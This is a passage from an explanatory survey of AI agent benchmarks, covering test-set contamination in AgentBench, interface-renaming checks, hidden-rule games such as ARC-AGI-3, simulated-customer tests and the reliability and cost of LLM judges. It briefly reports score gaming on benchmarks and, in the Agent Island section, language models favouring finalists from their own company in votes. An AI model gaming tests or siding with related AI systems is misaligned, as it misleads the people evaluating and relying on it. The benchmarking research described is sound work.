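AgentBench's strongest protection against contamination was its private test set. In 2023, the team published only the smaller development set, with its answers and checking scripts, but it released the full data for both sets with version 0.2. The 2024 conference paper confirms that all the datasets are public, so developers can now train a model on the test tasks, deliberately or by accident. The tasks remain in use. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), a study of agents trained on records of successful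 tasks, uses 144 operating-system, 300 database and 150 knowledge-graph tasks, the same numbers as in the original test set.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how much a leak would help by deliberately contaminating a model. Researchers could do this by training an agent on the public test tasks and their solutions, then testing it on the same tasks with a different setup. For the question about hidden files, they would only have to change the number of files in /home. This would change the correct answer but not the difficulty, so an agent that still submitted the old number would show that it had memorised it.

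## Memorised interfaces and environments that change

In trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), developers train a weaker model to imitate the trajectories of a strong model working through tasks. Training an agent this way in AgentBench's environments can raise its score by teaching it what each action does, or just which words to write. The score can't distinguish the two if the test uses the same commands as the training. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* tries to separate them with PIPE, a method that renames an environment's actions and changes nothing else.

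### Renaming the actions

PIPE puts a small program between the agent and the environment. The program replaces the original action names with new ones in everything the agent reads, and translates the agent's commands back. The tasks, the descriptions of the actions and the environment's behaviour stay the same. An agent that uses an original name gets an error message.

The researchers prepared two sets of new names. These are some of the names for a household game:

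| Original | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| go to | navigate to | z1 |
| take | grab | z2 |
| open | unseal | z4 |
| inventory | bag | z10 |

Several reviewers checked the synonyms, although a few are still odd. The symbols mean nothing by themselves, so the agent has to read the descriptions. If s₀ is the score with the original names, s₁ with synonyms and s₂ with symbols, the gap is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂) / 2 − s₀

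A clearly negative gap suggests that the agent relied on the old names, unless the new ones make the task harder for everyone.

The team tested agents in 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, a similar collection. The largest drops came in AgentBench's web shopping, where PIPE changed only two names, "search" and "click":

| Agent | Original | Synonyms | Symbols | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
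| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 | −18.5 |
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | −53.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | −57.4 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | −49.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 | −39.3 |

The AgentLM models are versions of Llama 2 trained on AgentBench trajectories, and Agent-FLAN's training data also came from AgentBench. All four models scored close to or above GPT-4o mini with the original names, but almost zero when symbols replaced them.

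The scores of the three GPT models, which the study counts as untrained, mostly changed little across the six environments. The clearest exception is GPT-5-mini's drop under symbol names. GPT-4o mini also dropped in the operating system environment, scoring 21.5 with the original names, 22.2 with synonyms and 6.9 with symbols. Meaningless names may be harder for some models to use. The GPT models may also have seen WebShop's original commands in training.

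Agent-FLAN, whose developers designed its training to separate the format of a reply from the reasoning, had stable scores in the other five AgentBench environments. But its initial scores were 0 in the household game and 2.5 on the knowledge graph, so they could hardly fall. The best evidence of its stability comes from the database environment, where it scored 28.3, 29.3 and 26.3.

Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The household scores in AgentBench are all multiples of five, which suggests 20 tasks rather than the 50 the study lists. GPT-5-mini's gap of −12.5 points there would then be only two or three tasks. The AgentLM models' results in the database environment are also erratic. The largest model fell from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms, while the smallest rose from 24.0 to 31.7.

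### What survived the new names

The AgentBench comparison has a weakness, because it sets old Llama 2 models with extra training against different, more capable models without it. A weak model might adapt badly to new names whatever its training. For AgentGym, the researchers therefore trained four models themselves and tested each one before and after. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores in three environments:

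| Environment | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |
| Science experiments | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
| Household | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |

In web shopping, about 90% of the improvement remained with the new names. The model had evidently learned something about how to find a suitable product, which helps whether the button is called "click" or "press". In the science environment, less than half of the improvement remained. In the household game, training raised the score by five points with the old names but lowered it by 10 to 15 with the new ones, so a tester who used only the original version would have missed the drop.

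*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* attributes the differences to the number of actions a model must learn in each environment. Web shopping has two actions, so every training example gives practice with the same few commands. The household game has 13 and the science environment has 26. With so many actions and limited data, it is easier for a model to copy familiar phrases than to learn what each action does. The paper suggests breaking long trajectories into simpler ones that each focus on one tool.

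This cannot be the whole explanation, because AgentBench and AgentGym both use WebShop and have two action names to change, yet the AgentLM models' performance collapsed and Qwen3-8B's hardly changed. The base models and training data also differed, and the study does not test their effects separately.

The trained agents often kept using old action names after the environment corrected them. In one shopping task, the agent tried to "click" on a filter, was told that the action was invalid and that it should use "press", and then tried "click" again. After training, Gemma 3 4B used an old name 13 to 14 times per science task, compared with at most 0.15 times before. Such an agent may still know which shirt to buy, so a score near zero can understate what it has learned about shopping, but a useful agent also needs to follow plain corrections.

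Training also reduced performance for reasons unrelated to the names. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 80% to 16% in a maze game with the original commands, and from 88% to 20% in the word game Wordle.

### Interface Reliance

A drop in score shows that new names cause trouble but not how strongly an agent prefers the old ones. To measure this preference, the researchers gave agents both names for every action and counted which they used. If an agent uses the original names n_ori times in a task and the synonyms n_syn times, its Interface Reliance over K tasks is

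IR = exp( (1/K) · Σ log( (n_ori + α) / (n_syn + α) ) )

The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio of 3 means the agent uses the old names about three times as often in a typical task. The team ran every test twice, swapping the order in which the prompt lists the names, to cancel out any effect of that order.

The formula is a geometric mean, which stops a few long tasks from dominating the result. If an agent uses only one synonym in the first task and only 20 original names in the second, the ratios are (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21. Their arithmetic mean is 10.75, while their geometric mean is about 3.2.

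In AgentBench's household game, the value was 15.5 for AgentLM-14b (which the study also calls 13b) and 9.9 for AgentLM-70b, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In this version of the game, PIPE changes only the labels in front of the agent's thought and action, from THOUGHT and ACTION to THINK and MOVE, and does not rename actions such as "take" or "open". The highest values in the study therefore reflect a habit of writing certain labels. The science environment gives better evidence about the actions themselves. The four trained models had values between 2.7 and 7.7 there, and no untrained model exceeded 1.1.

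In web shopping, the two AgentLM models had values of 1.00 and 0.93, which means no preference for the old names, even though their scores collapsed when those names disappeared. The constant α may explain this, because an agent that makes no valid calls under either name gets a ratio of (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1, the same as an agent that uses both equally. Whatever the reason, a value near 1 does not prove that an agent can cope with a new interface.

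Interface Reliance can still help developers decide when to stop training. Over eight passes of training on AgentBench trajectories, Qwen3-8B's database score at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, while Interface Reliance increased. The score with the new names later recovered. The recovery was weaker in the operating system environment, and in the science environment the gap between the two scores never closed. A developer who looked only at the score with the original names could have picked a version that depended more on those names.

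Renaming commands does little to stop an agent from submitting a leaked answer. PIPE can reveal training on the interface, but it keeps the tasks fixed. Other designs vary the interaction itself by hiding the rules, adding opponents or having a simulated user reveal a request gradually.

### Rules the agent has to discover

An agent cannot rely on a memorised procedure if it does not know what kind of system it faces. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) hide a function from the model. The model gets a limited number of turns, usually 10 or 20, to choose inputs and see the outputs. It then has to predict the outputs for inputs it has not tried.

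Suppose the hidden function is a cipher. A model that submits "aaaa" and gets back "bcde" can guess that the first letter moves one place along the alphabet, the second two places and so on. Submitting "bbbb" and getting "cdef" supports the guess. In the test, the model should then encrypt "cab" as "dce". An ordinary word would have been a less informative first input, because its letters and their positions would change together. (The example is invented.)

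Yin and colleagues' benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 such environments of six kinds: programs, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents with a hidden strategy. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 19 models tested, with more than 70% on most easy environments and around 40% on most hard ones. They found that the models were poor at planning informative experiments, though much stronger models have appeared since.

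Some of the hidden rules are familiar textbook programs, including bubble sort, Fibonacci numbers and the sieve of Eratosthenes. A model may recognise one of these from a few outputs and fill in the rest from memory. The 96 environments are also a fixed set. Yin and colleagues can add more by describing a new rule in ordinary language and having language models write and debug the code, but a model also determines when the code is correct.

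### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games in which the agent is not told the goal or what the keys do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) covers how the ARC Prize Foundation built and scored them. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

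The foundation took several steps against memorisation:

- It published only 25 games and kept 110 private. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and the other half are for a competition.
- It gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones and made them harder.
- It checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.
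- It had programs press keys at random up to a million times, to make sure that luck alone would not get an agent past the easy first level.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people solved each one. A typical person might not solve them all.

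The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. If it completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Squaring makes inefficiency expensive, so an agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets only 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the score is

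E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15

An unfinished level scores zero, and the total cannot exceed the weight of the completed levels. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the next two and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%, although it has finished three of the five levels. Exploratory actions also count, so an agent has to learn the rules quickly.

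When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent could score this low and still complete some levels. For example, one that finished only the first level of every game, using five times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.27%.

### Why one model got two scores

Scores then rose quickly, partly because testers changed the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol: keeping the model's earlier reasoning available on later turns, and compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

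ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports results for a newer model with two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. The scores are percentages on the private games for commercial models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
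|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote the rules of a game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December.

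Astra scored 62.7% even with the standard harness, while the best models had scored below 1% six months earlier, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in attributing the higher score to the harness alone. But the harness clearly matters. Reasoning effort made a difference of 24 points with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter, probably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again.

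The foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. In early tests, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The human designers had in effect supplied part of the solution. This objection does not apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about the games. The result with the adapter is more useful to a company that wants to know what an agent can do in practice, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

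Neither result shows how much a model had practised on similar games. Developers can build imitations of the 25 public games. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its main ranking, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. As with other private tests, running a commercial model on the private games exposes them to its developer. The foundation acknowledges this as a small risk.

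The foundation's competition allows specially built systems, so a score partly reflects how well people prepared the system. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline, which makes private games less likely to leak during testing.

### Finding the rules and using them

A low score on a game with hidden rules can mean that the agent never discovered the rules or that it couldn't plan well after discovering them. *DiG-bench* (2026) separates these two causes by having models play text games twice, once without the rules and once with them. If a model wins only when given the rules, the difficulty lies in discovering them. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all but one of the games when given the rules.

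The DiG-bench team also made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games to find out how much of the difficulty comes from reading a grid. The versions are approximate because some of the puzzles are spatial and cannot be turned into short strings of text without changing the logic.

New games can also follow familiar conventions. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, built 12 games from scratch and showed screenshots of them to a model. It recognised none of them, compared with between 67% and 100% of the games in three older benchmarks, but it correctly described how half of the new games worked. This does not necessarily mean the games had leaked, because a picture of a runner approaching an obstacle makes the rules fairly obvious, but an agent that can guess the rules from a picture has less to discover.

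Lin and colleagues also had four leading agents replay the same games. After each round, a language model used the recordings to rewrite a short page of advice for the agent. All four agents improved, usually reaching their best score before the last round. These gains did not always carry over to variants of the games that they had not practised.

### Opponents that change their play

Agent Island varies the test by having models compete with one another. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, based it on the television show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote each other out. A game has seven players, all language models with anonymous names:

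1. Each player chooses another for a private conversation.
2. Every player gives a short speech on why it should stay.
3. The players vote in secret, and the one with the most votes is out. Everyone then updates its notes on the game.
4. After five such rounds, two players remain. Both make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

A player who betrays others to survive may lose those players' votes at the end. No fixed series of moves wins, because the right choice depends on what the others say and do. In the third round of one game, a player pointed out that two rivals had used almost the same wording in their speeches and accused them of coordinating. Both rivals and an ally of one of them voted against the accuser, who was eliminated. One of the rivals went on to win.

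To rank the models, Murphy used a Plackett–Luce model, a statistical method that gives each one a skill λ. The chance that model i wins is its share of the total skill in the game:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Against six players with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would have a 5.64 / (5.64 + 6) = 48% chance of winning, compared with 14% if the winner were random. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. Murphy puts the probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2 at 99.8%. The results don't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

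When the two finalists came from different companies, models from a finalist's company were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to vote for that finalist. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and a statistically insignificant 3.7 points for Anthropic's. The players had anonymous names, so the models were presumably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning.

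This preference affects the ranking because a finalist benefits when the voters include models from the same company, and 11 of the 49 models, including the top four, came from OpenAI. The formula is based on the assumption that a model's skill is the same whichever other models are playing, and Murphy accepts that the votes cast doubt on this. GPT-5.5's lead is probably too large to come only from the votes of other OpenAI models, but smaller differences further down the ranking could depend on which models took part.

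Murphy argues that adaptive opponents limit the risk of contamination. A model cannot rely on a memorised answer against them, but the rules stay the same and the full game records are public, so a developer could train a model on the speeches that won votes or have it play thousands of games against available models. Murphy did not test how much such practice would help. The game also rewards persuading other language models, which may not require the same skills as persuading people.

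### Customers who explain themselves gradually

Many real tasks begin with an incomplete request. Tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, tests this with conversations between a customer-service agent and a customer played by a language model. The agent works for a shop or an airline and has company rules to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. The simulated customer has private instructions describing what it wants, which it reveals over several turns.

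Suppose a customer asks to exchange a jacket for a larger size. The shop's rules allow only one exchange per order, and the customer's instructions say that it also wants to exchange a pair of shoes from the same order. A careful agent asks whether anything else needs exchanging before it acts. A hasty one exchanges the jacket, hears about the shoes in the next message and can no longer help. Both agents may have been polite and accurate in every reply. (This case is invented too.)

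At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The agent can phrase its replies in any way. Because the customer's wording varies, tau-bench repeats each conversation and measures reliability. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

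pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The final figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has an ordinary success rate of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15 / 28, or 54%. A business that answers thousands of customers may care more about the second figure.

The simulated customer can make mistakes. It may leave out a detail from its instructions, invent one, reveal everything in the first message or accept an offer it should refuse. The agent can then serve that customer correctly and still fail, because the program checks for the result the instructions describe. Repeating the conversation averages out occasional slips but not a mistake the customer makes every time. Testers need to read some of the failed conversations to find out whether the agent or the customer caused the failure.

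tau²-bench, a 2025 follow-up, gives the customer tools as well. In a technical-support case, for example, the agent has to talk the customer through changing the settings on a phone. The customer can only report what the simulated phone shows, which leaves less room to make things up.

Revealing a task gradually gives limited protection if the task has leaked. The conversation changes each time, but the customer's instructions, the database and the correct final state stay the same. An agent that had memorised the jacket task would have the details about the shoes before the customer mentioned them. To prevent this, testers would have to change the orders and the requests as well as the wording.

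### Patterns that remain learnable

As with question generators, developers can train a model on imitations of a test. This may have happened with ARC-AGI-3's two predecessors, which use static puzzles with coloured grids. No model could memorise the answers, because each puzzle was unique and the official test was private, but the private puzzles resembled the public ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, then check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of such puzzles, a model would find little in the private test that was new.

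The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the puzzles represented each colour by a number, and the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but it does not show how many points the model gained from it.

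A similar limit applies even when the questions depend on what the agent has done. In *EMemBench*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let an agent play a game and then ask it roughly 80 questions about that session, such as how many wooden swords it had at step 120. A program takes the answers from the game's records. The answers could not have leaked, because they did not exist before the agent played. Without an added memory system, GPT-5.1 answered 49.7% of the questions correctly for text games and 43.8% for a game with pictures.

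The questions come from fewer than 40 templates for each type of game. A developer could train an agent to keep a running count of everything the templates ask about. This would raise its score without improving its general memory. Some questions also refer to events that never happened, and an agent can do well on these if it often replies that there is no answer. With one added memory system, GPT-5.1 got 92.1% of these questions right but only 43.4% of the simplest ordinary ones.

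Agents that play differently get different questions, so EMemBench can restrict the questions to the same number of early steps or give every agent the same recorded session. The recorded session makes the comparison fairer, but it makes that part of the benchmark a fixed test again.

An agent with access to the web may also find the answers during the test, even if they were never in its training data.

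## Grading, cost and comparison with fixed tests

A benchmark can resist contamination and still give misleading scores if the marking is wrong or the test is so small that chance decides the ranking. Fixed multiple-choice tests have few such problems. A program marks them at almost no cost, every model answers the same questions, often thousands, and old results stay on the same scale as new ones. Dynamic and multi-turn tests lack some of these advantages, including easy marking.

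### Marking by program

Grading is most reliable when a program can compute the right answer, as in DyVal and BeyondBench. Most of the remaining mistakes involve replies in a format the program can't read. Comparing the wording of short written answers with an answer key misses many correct replies, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) adds that the key itself may leave out acceptable answers.

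AgentBench and tau-bench mostly let an agent use any method and then check the result, such as the contents of a table. This is fairer than comparing its commands with a sample solution, but someone has to foresee every acceptable result. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models from different companies reviewed each trajectory and its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the failures, including all those on which the models disagreed.

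The benchmarks were at fault in 15.3% of the cases (95% confidence interval 10.4–22.0%). In 10.7%, the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected the result. In the other 4.7%, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate varied with the kind of check. WebArena, which compares text, web addresses and page contents, had rejected correct work in 5 of 23 failures, while WorkArena, which checks particular database records, had no detected errors in 24. With so few cases per benchmark, these differences are only rough.

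If an agent has a recorded success rate of 60% and 10.7% of its recorded failures are really successes, correcting those errors raises its rate to 60 + 0.107 × 40 = 64.3%. But Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so they could not count failures that a benchmark had recorded as successes. Correcting those would lower the rate.

Such errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose the checking program rejects every correct solution to 5% of the tasks. For an agent that passes half of all tasks, those tasks account for a tenth of its failures. A perfect agent would score 95%, and all its failures would be grading errors. SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem.

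### How closely evaluators agree with people

A conversation has no final state to check, so KIEval relies on an evaluator. To compare its ratings with people's, Yu and colleagues took 100 interviews from all seven candidates and five benchmarks and cut each to a single round. Three people rated the replies from 1 to 4. The evaluator's overall ratings correlated at 0.81 with the average human rating, compared with 0.52 for MT-Bench's grading method. Agreement was highest on logic (0.77) and accuracy (0.76) and lowest on conciseness (0.61).

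The three annotators were co-authors of the paper, though they had not seen the models' replies before. Single rounds also leave out the follow-up questioning that KIEval was designed for. For whole-interview scores, the correlation was 0.77, and it fell to 0.69 without the decreasing weights and early stopping.

A correlation also hides differences in strictness, because an evaluator that adds ten points to every score has the same correlation as before. Yu and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the ARC-Challenge interviews as well as GPT-4, and every score rose:

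| Candidate | Graded by GPT-4 | Graded by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 74.4 | 91.0 |

With a different evaluator, the candidates' order stayed the same, but GPT-3.5's lead over LLaMA 2 70B shrank from 11.4 points to 2.3. The two evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.82, apparently from 18 pairs of scores, six for each of only three candidates. Scores from different evaluators are therefore not comparable. The gap between Yi-6B's benchmark accuracy and its interview score, which raised the suspicion of contamination, would also have looked different with another evaluator. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had warned that ratings of single answers would probably shift more than pairwise comparisons when the evaluator changes.

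LLMEval-Fair, which draws its questions from a bank of Chinese exam questions, reports 90% agreement between GPT-4o's marks and those of human experts. The figure is really a Cohen's kappa of 0.907. Kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of the answers at random, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. A kappa of 0.907 therefore indicates closer agreement than a raw agreement of 90.7% would. Conversations are harder to mark consistently than exam answers, and the three people who rated KIEval's conversations had an average kappa of 0.62 with one another.

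Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the same 1,300 answers, to see whether evaluators favour models from their own family. They report a bias of at most 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 3, which they treat as no bias. However, 0.12 is equivalent to four points on the 100-point scale, which is more than the 2.4 points separating the top two models.

In the largest recent comparison, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 evaluators in about 541,000 judgments. On human preferences from MT-Bench, the evaluators' raw agreement with people was 79–85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38–0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap. If either answer is equally likely to win, 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. The raw figures also leave out comparisons that people judged a tie,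 and the evaluators probably did badly on those.

An evaluator can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability above 0.95 in repeated runs but favoured one position so strongly that answers shown there won about 69% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was within half a percentage point of 50%. None of the 21 evaluators had more than a slight preference for longer answers, a bias that used to be a serious problem. KIEval avoids position bias by rating one reply at a time, and TreeEval reduces it by comparing each pair in both orders.

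Other evaluators are less consistent. One in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. Testers can reduce such problems by using several evaluators. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families agreed with human ratings more closely than one large model did. Averaging across evaluators does not correct mistakes they all share.

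### Candidates that are stronger than their evaluator

Yu and colleagues assume that the evaluator is more capable than the candidate. That was true when GPT-4 graded LLaMA 2, but a benchmark that keeps the same evaluator for years will eventually test models stronger than the evaluator. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's ability at a task may affect how validly it can judge other models' work on that task.

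Norman and colleagues' results support this. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human choice in MT-Bench and the correct answer in JudgeBench, a set of 350 problems on which one answer is objectively better:

| Evaluator | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
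| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1 | 66.4 |

GPT-4o predicts which answer people will prefer almost as well as the newest models do. But when judging which answer is correct, it is wrong a third of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. An evaluator's success at predicting human preferences is therefore weak evidence that it can catch a capable candidate's mistakes.

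Grading is much easier with an answer key. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the verified answer and a worked solution before marking. They agreed on 97.6% of 2,634 replies, a kappa of 0.95. An answer key probably also explains how GPT-4o can mark LLMEval-Fair, even though it scored only 82.5 on the test itself and the best model scored 93.7. The question bank includes answers, so GPT-4o presumably only had to recognise a correct reply. Without a key, evaluators tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*.

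The answer key also has to be right. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), evaluators followed a false reference solution, which made their marks much less accurate, although they still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), by contrast, found that when researchers replaced the name in an answer key with a wrong one, evaluators often graded from their prior knowledge instead of the key. This could matter if a language model marked a test like LastingBench, which deliberately changes the facts in a text.

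Ranking candidates may be easier than marking them accurately. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three small models grade answers to 615 questions by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three graders produced the same ranking. But three candidates can be ranked in only six ways, and the graders could all miss the same errors, which the comparison could not reveal because it did not include human marks.

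*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a larger group. It used the strongest models of one half-year as evaluators to predict the ability of models from the next, 16 in all. Pairwise comparisons gave better predictions than absolute scores. Switching between these methods changed the squared prediction error by a median of 0.78, compared with 0.30 for switching among the three strongest evaluators. An older evaluator can therefore still be useful if it has a second answer to compare with the candidate's.

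KIEval's evaluator grades each follow-up without an answer key or a second answer for comparison, and nobody checks whether it could answer the question itself. It could mark down a correct reply from an expert candidate or accept a convincing wrong one. JudgeAgent is less prone to these errors because it writes an answer along with each follow-up, based on a reference text.

Testers can correct for an evaluator's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Suppose it passes a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If it passes a share m of all answers, the true share of correct answers is

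p = (m − f) / (t − f)

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and marks 65% of a candidate's answers correct, the candidate is right 60% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes such error rates in its estimates and can let them differ between kinds of answer. People still have to grade a sample of answers to measure the rates, and the sample should come from the candidate being tested, since a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

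### What the tests cost

At GPT-4's prices in 2023 and 2024, KIEval cost about $27 for one candidate on one benchmark, with 200 interviews of five rounds each. Most of the money went on grading:

| Role | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactor | 557,000 | 28,000 | $6.41 |
| Evaluator | 1,546,000 | 203,000 | $21.55 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices at the time, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The evaluator used 75% of the tokens and accounted for 77% of the cost, because it reads the conversation and its own earlier grades in every round and writes a comment on each criterion. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 evaluator calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions being graded.

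Generating the candidate's answers takes additional computing time. On Nvidia A100 chips, an interview session took 0.74 hours for the smallest LLaMA 2 model and 9.38 hours for the largest.

Yu and colleagues estimate that KIEval would cost $2,796 for 100 candidates, while comparing every pair of candidates would cost $79,200. The second figure comes from 4,950 pairs at $16 each. For n candidates, it is

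16 · n(n − 1) / 2

With up to four candidates, comparing every pair is cheaper than KIEval. Comparing every pair is also unnecessary, because each model can be compared with a fixed reference, as in TreeEval. This would take 99 comparisons for 100 models, or $1,584 at the same price per comparison. The ranking may then depend on the reference, as TreeEval's results show.

AgentBench's test set has 1,091 tasks and takes about 13,000 calls to the model. Liu and colleagues compare this to MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. But each call after the first in an AgentBench task also includes the record of earlier turns. If each turn adds the same amount of text, a task with T turns sends that amount T(T + 1)/2 times, which is 15 times for a database task with five turns and 630 times for a household task with 35. AgentBench cuts the record off at about 3,500 tokens, so the 13,000 calls take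 at most about 45 million input tokens. Providers can also reduce the cost by storing text that a model has already processed.

Newer agent tests use longer tasks. According to Dong and colleagues, episodes in the original OSWorld benchmark took roughly 30 actions, while tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Running these longer tests can therefore cost far more per task than running the early agent benchmarks did, even if tokens get cheaper.

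With a fixed test, by contrast, most of the money goes on writing it. GPQA's questions cost more than $120,000, about as much as interviewing 4,300 candidates with KIEval at the old prices. That works out to $240 per model if testers use GPQA on 500 models, but $2,400 per model if the questions leak after 50. KIEval still needs seed questions that someone has already written, so it can't completely replace a fixed test.

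### How much chance affects a score

Long tasks also tempt researchers to use few of them. GPT-4's success rate of 78% in AgentBench's household environment means that it solved 39 of 50 tasks. If tasks are independent, a success rate p on n tasks has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 · √(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.115

The margin of error is about 11 points in either direction. The next two models, both Claude models, scored 58% and 54%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to rank them. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 730 tasks. At 35 turns each, the household environment alone would need around 25,600 calls, twice as many as the whole test set needs now.

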